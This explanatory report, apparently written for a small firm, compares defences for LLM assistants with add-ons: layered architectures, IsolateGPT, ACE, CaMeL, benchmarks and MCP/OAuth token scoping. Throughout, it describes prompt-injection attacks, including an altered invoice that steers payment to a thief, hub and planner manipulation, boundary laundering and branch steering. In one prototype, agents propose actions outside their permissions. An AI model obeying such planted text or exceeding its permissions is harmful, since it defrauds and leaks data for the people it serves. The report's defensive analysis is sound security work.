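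The hardware layer runs the model and the add-ons' code. It includes accelerators (chips, such as GPUs, that run models quickly) and edge devices, such as phones and wearables, that do the computing near the user. It also includes sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach, and trusted execution environments (TEEs), which are designed to stop the machine's operator from reading their contents.

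The web has a similar arrangement. The author of a web page doesn't need to know whether the reader is using a laptop or a phone, or a cable or mobile connection. Browser makers, network operators and chip companies can all replace their part without asking the author.

### One request through the layers

Suppose an employee returns from a trip and asks the assistant to enter a hotel's PDF invoice as an expense claim. The paper doesn't specify the messages that pass between layers, so this example shows only one way the design could work.

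1. The application gathers the context: the firm's expense rules, the descriptions of its add-ons and the employee's request. It passes this text to the protocol layer and asks for a model to process it.
2. The protocol layer checks that the request comes from the firm's assistant and that this employee may use it. It picks a machine with a suitable model and sends the text there in encrypted form.
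3. The hardware layer runs the model, perhaps on rented accelerators in a data centre. The model proposes running the invoice skill's script on the PDF, and that proposal comes back up to the application as text.
4. The application sends down a second request with the script and the PDF. The protocol layer authorises it separately and might choose the employee's own laptop. There, a sandbox lets the script open the PDF and nothing else.
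5. The hotel's name, the amount and the hotel's bank account number come back up and enter the context. After another trip to the model, the application has a proposed call to the expenses server.
6. The protocol layer checks that the assistant may submit claims for this employee, then sends the three details to the expenses vendor, whose machine records the claim.

The firm could replace the model in step 3 without changing the skill, or move the script from the laptop to a server without changing the expense rules. The sandbox in step 4 would stop a malicious script from reading saved passwords. Step 6 is a good point to delete unneeded details or ask a person for approval.

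Step 2 also creates a risk, because a protocol layer that can select any suitable machine can also determine which company receives the firm's data. The data-flow map could then change from one request to the next. The firm would have to limit the protocol layer to a list of permitted operators, which would reduce the design's flexibility.

The separation also does little about prompt injection. Suppose someone altered the PDF before it reached the employee, adding hidden text with a different bank account number and an instruction for assistants to use it. The script extracts the text correctly, and the model copies the wrong account number into the claim. The protocol layer passes the claim on because it is a permitted type of request from a known employee. Every layer has worked as designed, but the firm will pay the wrong account unless whoever approves the claim compares it with the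 visible invoice.

### What the proposal leaves unsolved

Hou and colleagues acknowledge that isolating a plug-in can slow it down or remove functions it needs. A mail add-on, for example, is useless if it can't reach the mail server. They suggest lighter sandboxes and permissions that adjust to the user's intention and the risk of the task, but leave both to future research. A permission system that has to judge intention would face much the same problem as the model, because an attacker's text can misrepresent what the user wants.

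Sending tasks to other machines can leak data on the way or at the destination. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, would help in principle. So would secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result without showing one another their inputs. Hou and colleagues say both are often too slow for real-time use. Removing personal details first is faster but can make the model's answers worse. They also worry that nobody can yet efficiently remove a person's data from a trained model on request. This matters only if the data was used for training. For an office, copies in the logs of several machines are probably a more common problem.

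Testing also gets harder. A model may answer the same request differently twice, so errors are hard to reproduce, and according to the paper, prompt injection can span several layers. Standard methods such as fuzz testing, which feeds a program many odd inputs, don't capture how a model responds to wording. Even ordinary software can fail between components, as the Plugin4Shell flaw showed.

The last problem the paper concedes is securing the devices. An attacker with access to a device may copy its model, tamper with its firmware or exploit a back door in the chip, and the paper says that watermarks and encrypted storage are not foolproof. Smart glasses and other wearables also have to respond quickly, which limits how much protection they can run. Theft of the model mostly hurts the company that owns it. The firm has more reason to worry about the firmware, because whoever controls it may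 be able to see everything the device processes.

Hou and colleagues argue for a design, but they didn't build it, measure anything or set out a threat model, which is a description of who the attacker is and what they can do. Their claims that the design would improve modularity, efficiency and compatibility are predictions. On security, they propose a research agenda, much of which consists of protections the firm would want before moving its customer records.

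A revised version widens the comparison to four ways of delivering LLM applications. App stores make applications easy to develop but tie them to one platform. Agents can act autonomously but have no common way to communicate. Self-hosted services give the customer control but are harder to deploy. Running applications on devices improves privacy and response times, within the limits of the hardware. The revision also renames the layers infrastructure, protocol and application. "Infrastructure" suits the firm better than "hardware", since an office that rents a model over the internet chooses a supplier and seldom thinks about chips. Self-hosting is a useful addition because it is the most direct way to avoid depending on a platform, but this firm has no one to maintain the system.

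### Other layered designs

A year before the proposal, Mei, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had built *AIOS*, a system with application, kernel and hardware layers. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls which programs can use which resources. In AIOS, an agent can't use the model or a tool directly. It sends a request such as `tool_run` to the kernel, which queues the request, checks the agent's access rights where necessary and passes the request to the right module. The kernel can also pause an agent's request to the model, save the partial answer and resume it later, so that a long task doesn't hold up other agents.

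AIOS ran agents up to 2.1 times faster than existing frameworks, under which agents working at the same time could overfill the GPU's memory, fail and retry. AIOS made them wait their turn. This speedup doesn't show whether the kernel would stop an attack. AIOS also gives each agent its own block of memory for its conversation and tool results. This keeps different agents' histories apart, but it doesn't separate the results that one agent gets from different tools. Mei and colleagues say hardware is "not the main focus", and their kernel accesses it through the ordinary operating system.

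The biggest difference from the 2025 proposal is the middle layer. A kernel controls programs on a system that somebody administers, and a firm can install one by itself. A protocol has to work between organisations that may not trust each other, and it is of little use to a firm until the firm's vendors support it.

Other researchers have since used "agent operating system" to mean different things. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) notes that some designs are kernels for one computer, while others coordinate many devices or concentrate on governance, and it proposes a reference model for describing which jobs each design does. *AgentOS* (2026) would replace separate apps with skills that users define themselves, and would keep the existing operating system underneath, accessed through MCP. That would make new functions easy to assemble, but if the skills lacked the separation that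 apps have, they would need some other protection from one another.

Two designs focus more on security. *AgenticOS* (2026) has four layers, with a very small trusted kernel at the bottom. The kernel gives each agent its own encrypted or otherwise isolated memory and accepts only a few kinds of request, so an attacker who controls an agent has little to attack. *AgentKernel* (2026) surrounds the agent with a security kernel that every incoming message and outgoing action must pass through. The agent connects to this kernel through three narrow adapters, for the model, tools and storage, and a developer can replace the kernel without changing the agent's logic. AgentKernel also tracks where each item in the agent's memory came from, so that the agent doesn't later treat old or hostile text as a trusted fact.

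The middle layer may itself need to be several layers. Sander, Gidey and colleagues (2026) classified nine open-source protocols in *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* and found it unlikely that one could serve every purpose. A fixed message format such as MCP's takes little computation to process and is easy to adopt. Protocols that let two agents negotiate a format can handle more varied work, but negotiating takes time and tokens. Sander and colleagues therefore expect a stack, with simple protocols for describing what a service can do, MCP or something like it for calling tools, and more flexible protocols for long exchanges between agents. At the time of the study, only one of the nine protocols had a decentralised way of finding other agents. Four relied on a central registry, and the other four needed to know the address in advance.

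*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes the design closest to the application layer of the 2025 proposal. A portable file lists an application's agents, tools, data sources and points of human approval, and what each agent may do. Any compatible runtime could load the file. A component called the agent mesh then checks each tool call and message against the file and allows it, blocks it, removes part of the content or asks a person.

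Luo and Leon-Garcia built a small prototype with agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5. In 75 runs over three scenarios, they showed every agent the full list of tools without changing any agent's permissions. The agents proposed 187 actions outside their permissions, and the mesh stopped all of them. Luo and Leon-Garcia say these counts are "not a performance or security evaluation". Nobody was attacking the agents, and a script automatically approved whatever the mesh sent for human review. The runs show that a program outside the model can hold an agent to a written list of permissions, but not what happens when an attacker persuades an agent to misuse a tool it is allowed to use, as with the altered invoice.

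### Replaceable parts and isolated parts

People who call a design "decoupled" may mean that a customer can replace one part without changing the others, or that one part can't harm another. These properties are easy to confuse because both require a clear boundary, but a system can have either without the other. A phone's app store can keep every app in its own sandbox but not let any of them run on a rival phone. The eight add-ons in the firm's assistant can come from eight suppliers and be easy to replace, yet share one context through which one add-on could harm another.

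*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four open-source agents that users can extend with skills and tools: OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. The four represent different approaches, and two make security a main aim. None isolated its tools the way an operating system isolates programs. In all four, tools used one after another left their results in the same context.

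The two meanings diverge in IronClaw, which runs tools in a sandbox that limits their access to files and the network, but only when the agent calls them directly. Tools that the agent reaches through MCP, an open protocol, don't get that protection, so a user who replaces a local tool with an equivalent one on an MCP server loses the sandbox.

Replaceability can help an attacker. Pirch and colleagues note that a malicious skill may overwrite a helper script or register its own version of a trusted tool, so that the agent calls the attacker's program under the familiar name. They recommend fixed tool registration, a record of where each tool came from and checks on the arguments passed to it. The firm could still replace a skill itself through its shared folder of approved skills.

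The 2025 proposal is mostly about making parts replaceable. It separates the application, the protocol and the hardware, but all eight of the firm's add-ons are in the application layer, where one can steer another. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) offers a better set of boundaries for security. It sorts attacks by where isolation first breaks: between user and agent, agent and tool, agent and the place where code runs, one agent and another, or the whole system and its surroundings. The altered invoice crosses the last of these boundaries when its text enters the system from outside, and the 2025 proposal doesn't specifically assign any layer to stop it there.

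### The risks and the layers that could act on them

The table maps the risks found so far to the three layers. It describes what each layer could do if built well, which is more than the 2025 paper specifies.

| Risk | Layer that could act | What it could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A service receives data it doesn't need | Protocol | Remove unneeded details from each request | The service still gets what the task requires |
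| A service keeps or sells the data | Hardware, if the operator offers attestation | Show which code handles the data | Data that the code is designed to pass on |
| Outside text or one add-on's description steers another add-on | Application | Keep untrusted text apart when building the context | Text that the model has to read for the task |
| A misled assistant sends mail or changes a record | Protocol | Block the call or ask a person | Harmful calls that look normal |
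| A fake add-on uses a trusted name | Protocol | Verify the publisher's identity | Genuine publishers who mean harm |
| A malicious script steals passwords | Hardware | Run the script in a sandbox | Misuse of the files it was given |
| A framework runs model output as code | Hardware | Limit what the code can reach | The flaw itself, until someone fixes the framework |
| An add-on changes after review | Application | Install only the pinned version | Linked pages and remote servers |
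| A platform retires a product the firm relies on | Application and protocol | Use formats that other hosts accept | Features that only one host supports |

The hardest row to satisfy is the application layer's requirement to keep untrusted outside text apart. Sandboxes and identity checks are established technology, and the main question is whether vendors adopt them. Keeping untrusted text apart is difficult because the assistant often has to read that text to do its work. The firm can't stop its assistant from reading invoices, for example.

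Moving to an open protocol wouldn't by itself fill in the protocol rows either. Sander and colleagues found that privacy safeguards, compliance checks and policy enforcement were widely absent from the protocols they studied. Unless the host or a separate gateway supplies them, an open protocol may carry a harmful request as reliably as a legitimate one.

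## Separating add-ons from each other and from the planner

The three-layer proposal does little to separate the text of different add-ons, but other researchers have built hosts that do separate it. In an ordinary host, one model reads whatever the tools return and also acts as the planner, the component that decides which tool to call next. IsolateGPT, a prototype from 2024, gives each add-on its own model. In ACE and CaMeL, both from 2025, the planner decides the steps of a task before it sees any add-on's output.

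### Counting the paths of influence

With eight add-ons in one context, each can influence the other seven, which makes 8 × 7 = 56 directed paths. Suppose the firm could divide its add-ons into three compartments, each with its own model and context:

- mail, calendar and files
- expenses, customer records and the invoice skill
- web search and charts

The two compartments of three have 3 × 2 = 6 paths each and the compartment of two has 2, so 14 paths remain. A web page could no longer steer the mail add-on directly, which would have stopped the theft of customer quotes described earlier.

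But office work routinely crosses these boundaries. Paying an invoice that arrived by mail requires the hub (the program that passes messages between compartments) to let some information through from mail to expenses. That makes 15 paths, and the new one would be the most useful to a fraudster. If the hub also lets search results into the mail compartment, text from a web page can reach expenses through mail. The count measures how many routes an attacker could try, not how likely each one is to succeed.

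The manager can get some of the benefit without a new host. Where the product allows it, staff can start a fresh conversation for each kind of task and switch on only the add-ons that task needs. Saved memories and shared files may still carry text from one conversation to the next.

### The benchmarks

Researchers measure how often attacks on these designs succeed and what share of ordinary tasks the designs complete. They need both measures because a host that refused every request would stop every attack but complete no tasks.

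InjecAgent has 1,054 cases. In each, a user makes a harmless request, the tool that handles it returns text with a planted instruction, and the attack succeeds if the agent then calls one of the attacker's tools. The tool results are prepared in advance. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *AutoDojo* that AgentDojo, from 2024, is more realistic because the agent works in a simulated environment that its tool calls change. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals across office work, Slack, banking and travel.

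AgentDyn is a newer benchmark that covers shopping, GitHub and everyday errands. According to *StepGuard* (2026), a paper on models that check an agent's tool calls, AgentDyn's tasks include helpful instructions from third parties, so a defence that ignores every outside instruction would fail some of the tasks.

### IsolateGPT: one model per app

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) describes a sandboxed system of the kind that three researchers recommended after examining ChatGPT's plug-ins in 2023. The three helped build it. Wu and colleagues consider an attacker who has published a malicious app, or planted text that an honest app will read, and who wants to control another app or steal data. They assume the model and the machine it runs on are trustworthy, and they don't try to stop attacks that stay inside a single app.

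Each app runs in a "spoke", a separate process with its own model and memory. Suppose a user asks to email a report stored in a cloud drive.

1. The hub's planner, which is a model, reads the request and the apps' descriptions. It picks the email app to do the job and notes that the drive app may have to help.
2. The hub starts the email spoke and, with the user's permission, gives it the request and the data it needs.
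3. The model in the email spoke works out that it needs a file and asks the hub for that function, without learning which app provides it.
4. The hub replies with the format that requests and answers must follow. Ordinary programs, which planted instructions can't persuade, check each message and drop any that don't fit.
5. The hub asks the user to approve the exchange. If the hub's own plan didn't include it, the dialog carries a warning.
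6. The drive spoke returns the file. The email app needs approval again before it sends anything, because nobody can take back a sent email.

Wu and colleagues added 544 cases of theft from the host's memory to InjecAgent and ran all 1,598 attacks with GPT-4. On a similar system without isolation, 20.2% succeeded. On IsolateGPT, 7.6% reached a permission dialog, always with a warning. The test included no human users, so the real success rate is between 0% and 7.6%, depending on how many users would have clicked "allow".

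Isolation made the assistant slower but didn't reduce the number of tasks it completed. With or without isolation, it correctly answered every test query that needed one app or several independent apps, and 95% of those that needed apps to work together. With isolation, average time rose from 32 to 39 seconds for queries with a single app, and from 30 to 65 seconds for queries with several independent apps. In a sample of the queries, the cost was 1.85 times as high.

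The delay was under 30% for three-quarters of queries, but 42 of the 103 queries used no app. A script also granted every permission immediately, so the times exclude the seconds a person would spend reading permission dialogs. Wu and colleagues expect faster, cheaper models and some simple optimisations to remove much of the overhead.

### Attacks on the hub

A year later, *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated attacks on IsolateGPT using two ride-hailing apps, one of them malicious. In one attack, the malicious app's description instructed the planner to exclude the rival app, and the user saw only one fare. In another, the malicious app's output said that fare apps were compromised, and the hub stopped before calling the honest app. In a third, the output instructed the model to report an inflated fare for the rival, and the model did so.

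All of these attacks exploited the hub, where a model read what both apps had written, and left the isolation between the apps intact. If the model in the firm's hub read every add-on's text, all 56 paths between add-ons would return, each running through the hub.

Wu and colleagues had tried a similar fare attack, and it failed. They describe the two fares being brought together in an empty spoke after screening, while Li and colleagues describe a model in the hub that takes in each app's raw output. The planner attack also depends on a difference in assumptions, because Wu and colleagues treat app descriptions as vetted before the hub reads them. That seems a lot to ask of a reviewer, since Expedia's instruction to use its plug-in "ALWAYS" was in a store that OpenAI reviewed.

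### ACE: planning before choosing apps

ACE (Abstract-Concrete-Execute) assumes that an attacker may have written every part of an app, including its description. Its planner trusts only the user's request. ACE handles a request to summarize a document as follows.

1. The abstract planner reads the request and nothing else, not even the list of installed apps. It makes up the tools it would like to have, here a document loader and a text summariser, and writes a short program that uses them.
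2. The concrete planner looks for an installed app to fill each role. It judges each app separately, so one app's description can't argue against another app.
3. If several combinations would work, ACE prefers one that needs fewer privileges, such as access to files or the network.
4. A checker follows the data through the program before anything runs. If bank details labelled "financial" would reach a mail app cleared only for "personal" data, it rejects the plan.
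5. Each app runs in its own container. An ordinary program passes its output along as a number or a piece of text, and no planning model reads it.

None of InjecAgent's 1,054 attacks worked against ACE, and neither did the three attacks on the hub. But even with the best pair of models, ACE chose the right app and ran it without an error in only 75.2% of cases. When one model did both kinds of planning, it did so in 47.2% to 67.8% of cases. Most failures came from matching, since the abstract planner has to guess what kinds of tools the user has.

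Li and colleagues give no completion rate for the same requests without ACE, so it is hard to tell how many tasks fail because of it. They measured security and task completion but did not measure time or token use. ACE also handles one request at a time, with no follow-up questions, which would frustrate most office workers.

### CaMeL: turning a request into a program

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues designed CaMeL in 2025, building on an idea that Willison had published two years earlier. CaMeL uses two models. A privileged model writes a program from the user's request and never sees what the tools return. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL's interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes a successor. The interpreter labels each value with its source and who may see it. Before each call, it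 runs a policy, a small function that returns "allow" or "deny".

The attacker in this threat model controls the text that tools return. CaMeL's privileged model also reads the tools' descriptions, which *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) treats as trusted. A misleading description of the kind tested in MCPTox could therefore still reach the planner, so a firm using CaMeL would still have to vet descriptions and monitor them for changes.

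Suppose an employee opens a supplier's message and tells the assistant to "pay the invoice in this mail". The privileged model might write this:

```
message = read_selected_mail()
invoice = extract(message, "payee, account number, amount")
submit_payment(invoice)
```

1. The privileged model has read the request and the list of tools. It has not seen the message, so nothing in the message can add a line to the program.
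2. The interpreter runs the first line and stores the message, labelled as text from an outside sender.
3. For the second line, the interpreter hands the message to the quarantined model. It returns a payee, an account number and an amount, and all three inherit the label.
4. Before the third line, the interpreter runs the firm's payment policy. A sensible policy would compare an account number taken from a mail with the one on file for that supplier, and allow the payment only if they match.

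If the message contains a hidden instruction to forward the customer list to a stranger, the attack fails. The quarantined model may well try to follow it, but the model can't send mail, and the program has no line that sends mail. At worst, the model returns nonsense as the payee.

If the hidden text gives a different account number and no policy is in place, the interpreter would run the program as written and pay the thief. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) uses an altered recipient address as an example of what CaMeL blocks, but CaMeL blocks it only if somebody has written a rule that covers it. The suggested rule would also hold the first payment to every new supplier for a person to approve, which is probably a good idea anyway for a firm of 40.

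### How much work CaMeL still gets done

Ma and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel tasks, as one of ten defences. They went beyond the benchmark's fixed attacks by using a system that rewrites an attack several times, based on whether earlier versions worked, as a persistent attacker would.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Rewritten attacks that succeeded, no defence | Rewritten attacks that succeeded with CaMeL |
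|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall. Rewording an attack didn't make it more successful against CaMeL, which doesn't rely on recognising attacks. PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions, stopped all the fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini but let through 28.0% of the rewritten ones.

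CaMeL reduced task completion by at least 29 percentage points with every model except GPT-5.4-mini. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it lowered attack success from 1.8% to 0.5%, but task completion fell by 30 points. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes CaMeL's task performance as "comparable" to that of an undefended agent, which greatly overstates its performance with these models.

Larger models lose less performance under CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's designers, tested five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. They expect the loss to keep shrinking as models get better at writing plans. Part of the loss comes from poor documentation of tool outputs. The privileged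 model has to write code to handle a result it hasn't seen, so someone must first document the exact format of each tool's output.

Strong models also need the protection less, at least on benchmarks. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in an extended version of AgentDojo. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this does not show immunity, because the set of attacks was fixed. They cite a large public contest in which every frontier model tested was vulnerable to some attacks.

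The argument for CaMeL therefore depends on how much harm a single security failure would do. A 13-point loss is unacceptable for chart-making. For payments and customer records, a fixed plan with a written rule may be worth the failed tasks, because its protection doesn't depend on how well an attacker words the attack.

These two evaluations measured attacks and completed tasks, not time or tokens. But the plans are long. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which extends the design to agents that operate a desktop, reports that an average AgentDojo plan has about 52 lines of code for 5 tool calls.

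### When one agent hands work to another

Peters-Gill and colleagues also tested several agents working together, each protected by CaMeL. They asked three of these agents to send a colleague called Julie a Slack message summarizing job applicants. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to send a copy to an outside email address.

The agent that read the database and the agent in charge both treated the database's contents as untrusted. But the agent in charge then messaged the third agent, "send this summary to Julie", with the summary pasted in. The third agent treated the whole message as its user's instruction and sent the email as well. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of two or more such agents with one untrusted tool is vulnerable, because some request will always lead one agent to put a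 tool's output into another agent's instructions.

The proposed remedy sends the instruction in one field and anything that came from a tool in another, which the receiving planner can't read. The interpreter rejects any call that mixes the two. On the extended AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 0.0% with the two fields. On AssetOpsBench, using the two fields lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

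The firm would have this problem if its expenses vendor put its own agent behind the MCP server. The firm's host could carefully label the text of an invoice, then lose the label by sending that text to the vendor's agent in a plain sentence. To keep the label, both companies would have to use the same two fields.

### Tasks whose steps are in the untrusted text

A planner that can't read a message can't follow the instructions in it. Ma and colleagues sort requests by how much they depend on outside text. "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street" doesn't depend on any. "Pay the bill" in a named file specifies the action, but the amount and payee come from the file. With "Please do all the tasks I have on my TODO list" and a link to the list, even the actions come from outside text.

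Requests of this last kind are the most dangerous in an ordinary host. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, the benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time on these requests, compared with 43.3% on fully specified ones. Planning in advance also helps least here, because the privileged model can't write code for a to-do item it hasn't read. AgentDyn has more requests like this than AgentDojo, but Ma and colleagues' results for AgentDyn don't include CaMeL.

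Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of CaMeL's failures on ordinary tasks were of this sort, where the need for another step became clear only after a tool had returned its result. In some cases the program continued with the wrong data. One agent couldn't find readings for the requested dates and returned some for nearby dates instead, and the program, which had been written before the reply was available, used them.

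A planner can handle conditions it can't know in advance by writing branches, such as "if the invoice is overdue, pay it today; otherwise put it in Friday's batch". *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* relies heavily on branches, because a desktop can show an agent almost anything, and reports that they recover much of the lost performance. But branches also let an attacker choose which steps the agent takes, which researchers call branch steering. For example, anyone who can write "overdue" on an invoice can get it paid today. Peters-Gill and colleagues accept this risk because their guarantee covers only which steps are possible, and the attacker still can't add a new one.

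The firm may do best to split such requests into two steps. First, the assistant reads the supplier's message and lists the supplier's requests, with no other add-on switched on. An employee then picks an item and types the instruction. This takes longer, but the instruction now comes from the employee.

### Permission fatigue and the work of writing policies

All of these designs need a person to decide what is allowed, but they differ in when that person decides. IsolateGPT prompts the user during the task. An exchange between two apps can need consent at three points: when one app requests a function, when it sends its message to the other app, and when the reply comes back. If each of the firm's 40 employees had tasks that involved five such exchanges a day, and each exchange needed consent at all three points, they would see 40 × 5 × 3 = 600 dialogs a day between them. People who see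 many dialogs tend to stop reading them, which is called permission fatigue.

Wu and colleagues try to limit how often IsolateGPT asks users for permission. Software can check dates, whole numbers and web addresses without asking the user, and users can save a permission for a chosen length of time. The warnings should help users notice the few requests that matter. Li and colleagues criticise IsolateGPT for causing "significant user fatigue", especially in multi-step tasks, but neither team measured fatigue.

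Saved permissions also weaken the protection. Once an employee has permanently allowed the mail add-on to pass data to the expenses add-on, an invoice with an altered account number triggers no prompt until the final approval that IsolateGPT always requires for a payment.

ACE requires users to label each source of data in advance, including their own requests, and the checker will miss a leak if they forget a label. Li and colleagues suggest that other software could infer the labels from context. That would bring back some of the guesswork that ACE was meant to remove, since a wrong guess could also cause the checker to miss a leak.

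CaMeL requires someone to write and maintain its policies. The firm could start with policies for the add-ons that can do harm, such as mail and expenses. One rule might let the assistant send mail only to addresses that the employee typed or that are already in the customer records. The office manager could state each rule in a sentence, but the IT supplier would have to turn it into code and revise it when a tool changed. Peters-Gill and colleagues avoided this work by running their tests without any policies. Their 0.0% result therefore comes from fixed plans alone, which would not have protected the firm from the altered account number.

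ROPE, a newer defence that shares some authors with *AutoDojo*, uses a more general rule. It accepts a sensitive value, such as a payee, only if it can trace the value back to the user. With GPT-4o-mini, ROPE completed 59.6% of tasks, more than twice as many as CaMeL, but 4.4% of the rewritten attacks succeeded. ROPE may be the better choice for a firm that can't write detailed policies.

The interpreter is as critical to CaMeL as the hub is to IsolateGPT, and it has flaws too. Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss two that Garby and colleagues found in 2026. First, the interpreter can fail to track how untrusted data affects a value through a condition. Suppose a program sets `urgent` to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if the mail contains a certain word. When the word is missing, the value stays "no" and keeps its trusted label, even though it depended on the mail. The designers acknowledge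 this flaw and say the interpreter needs fixing. Second, CaMeL retries a plan after a failure, and the pattern of failures can leak information. Their own version doesn't retry.

### What today's hosts offer

The major hosts don't appear to have fully adopted any of these designs. Under the defences OpenAI has described for ChatGPT, the planner still reads the same context as before. Each of the four open-source agents that Pirch and colleagues examined also uses a single shared context.

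Developers who build their own host have more choice. Wu and colleagues released IsolateGPT's code and worked with LlamaIndex, an agent framework, to offer it as a ready-made package. The code for CaMeL and its multi-agent version is also public. These are research prototypes, unsuitable for handling expenses at a firm without a developer.

Commercial products have gone further in enforcing rules outside the model. Luo and Leon-Garcia cite NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs an agent in a sandbox under a written policy on files, passwords and network connections. This limits what a misled agent can reach, but the text from its add-ons still ends up in the same context.

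It helps to ask any vendor whether the model that chooses the next tool call also reads the raw text of incoming mail. If it does, whoever approves a payment should check the account number against the supplier's record rather than against the invoice.

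## Connecting add-ons through open protocols and limiting their permissions

The service that receives a call can refuse it, as the host can, and this works even if an attacker has completely misled the model. If the assistant's login at the expenses vendor allows it only to create drafts, no wording in an invoice can make it approve a payment. To enforce that limit, the vendor's server has to identify the caller and check what it is allowed to do. MCP and OAuth, the login standard it builds on, define much of how the server does this.

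### A tool call over MCP

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) host contains one client for each server it connects to, and each client communicates only with its own server. The MCP architecture guide states that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. The host keeps the conversation and controls what each server receives.

Suppose the expenses vendor's server offers four tools: `list_claims`, `create_draft`, `submit_claim` and `approve_claim`. The assistant would use the messages defined in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) to enter a hotel bill as follows.

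1. The client sends the request `tools/list`. The server returns each tool's name, description and argument schema.
2. The host adds these definitions to the model's context, along with the employee's request.
3. The model proposes a call to `create_draft`, and the host decides whether to allow it.
4. The client sends the call to the server.
5. The server creates the draft and returns a result such as "Draft 1042 created", which the host adds to the context. If an argument is wrong, the server returns an error, and the model can correct the argument and try again.

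Without its identification and version fields, the message in step 4 looks like this:

```
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "create_draft",
    "arguments": {"supplier": "Hotel Adler", "amount": 184, "currency": "EUR"}
  }
}
```

The protocol leaves several safety decisions to the host. It recommends, but doesn't require, that a person always be able to deny a tool call. A server can label a tool as read-only, but the host must not trust that label unless it trusts the server. Tool names need to be unique only within one server, so the specification advises hosts to add a prefix when two servers use the same tool name, such as `search`. The prefix shouldn't be the server's self-reported name, because a server can choose any name.

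A server can also publish a schema that its results must follow. This would give CaMeL's planner the documentation it needs, but the schema is optional, so the firm can't count on every vendor to provide one.

### What the July 2026 version changed

The current Model Context Protocol specification dates from 28 July 2026. In earlier versions, the client and server opened a session with a handshake, and the server could keep information about the client between calls. Now every request carries the protocol version and client details. The release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) presents this mainly as a way to make servers more reliable and easier to run on many machines, but the change also affects security.

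A server may no longer show different tools on different connections, but it may still vary the list according to the caller's permissions. If a login covers only drafts, the expenses server could leave out `approve_claim`, and the model would never read its description. Servers should also list their tools in a fixed order. If a firm saves a hash of each tool list, a new hash under the same permissions then usually means that a tool has changed.

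The header of each web request now also includes the tool's name. A gateway, a program that all calls pass through, can therefore block `approve_claim` without reading the message. The server must check that the header matches the message. Otherwise an attacker could write `list_claims` in the header and `approve_claim` in the message, and the gateway would let the call through.

Without sessions, a server that needs to link several calls gives the model a reference to send back later, such as draft number 1042. An attacker might guess that draft 1043 exists and ask for it. So the server has to check on every call that the draft belongs to the caller, as the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains. The vendor has to build this check into the server because the protocol can't perform it.

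### OAuth tokens and scopes

OAuth is an open standard that lets a person give a program access to their account on another service without sharing the password. An authorisation server issues the program an access token, a string that the program sends with each request. The token carries scopes, which are named permissions such as `files:read`. The expenses vendor can run the authorisation server itself or use another company's.

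In the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), connecting an employee's assistant to the expenses server takes these steps:

1. The client contacts the expenses server without a token. The server refuses the request and directs the client to a file that identifies the authorisation server. It should also name the scopes the request needs.
2. The client opens the authorisation server's page in the employee's browser. The employee logs in there and approves the scopes.
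3. The authorisation server sends the browser back with a one-time code. The client exchanges the code for an access token, using a secret to prove that it is the program that started the process.
4. The client sends the token with every call. The server checks that the token is valid, has not expired, is meant for this server and covers the action.
5. If the token doesn't cover the action, the server should refuse the call and name the missing scope. The client can then ask the employee to approve it, which is called step-up authorisation.

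Authorisation is optional in MCP. A server that offers only public information may not need it, and a server on the user's own computer takes its credentials from settings on that computer.

According to the Model Context Protocol (2025) changelog, clients have had to name the server they want a token for since June 2025. The firm's assistant connects to companies that don't know one another, and a dishonest web search company might try to use the token it received from the assistant at the expenses server. The expenses server must reject that token because it was issued for a different server.

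A server must not pass the user's token on to another service either. If the expenses vendor sends approved claims to an accounting company, the vendor's server must get a separate token from that company. If both companies accepted the same token, anyone who broke into one could use a stolen token at the other. The accounting company's log might also list the employee as the caller instead of the expenses server, which would make a theft harder to investigate. The rule doesn't limit where the vendor can send the claims themselves, so the data-flow map is still necessary.

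### What a narrow token prevents

Suppose a thief finds an expenses token in a log file, and the token belongs to a manager who may approve claims. The table compares a token that covers every expenses function for 90 days with one that allows "create draft" for 30 minutes.

| What the thief tries | All functions, 90 days | "Create draft", 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Read colleagues' claims and bank details | Works | Fails |
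| Approve a payment | Works | Fails |
| Create a draft with the thief's account number | Works | Works |
| Use the token the next day | Works | Fails |
| Use the token at the mail provider | Fails, if the provider checks the recipient | Fails, if the provider checks the recipient |

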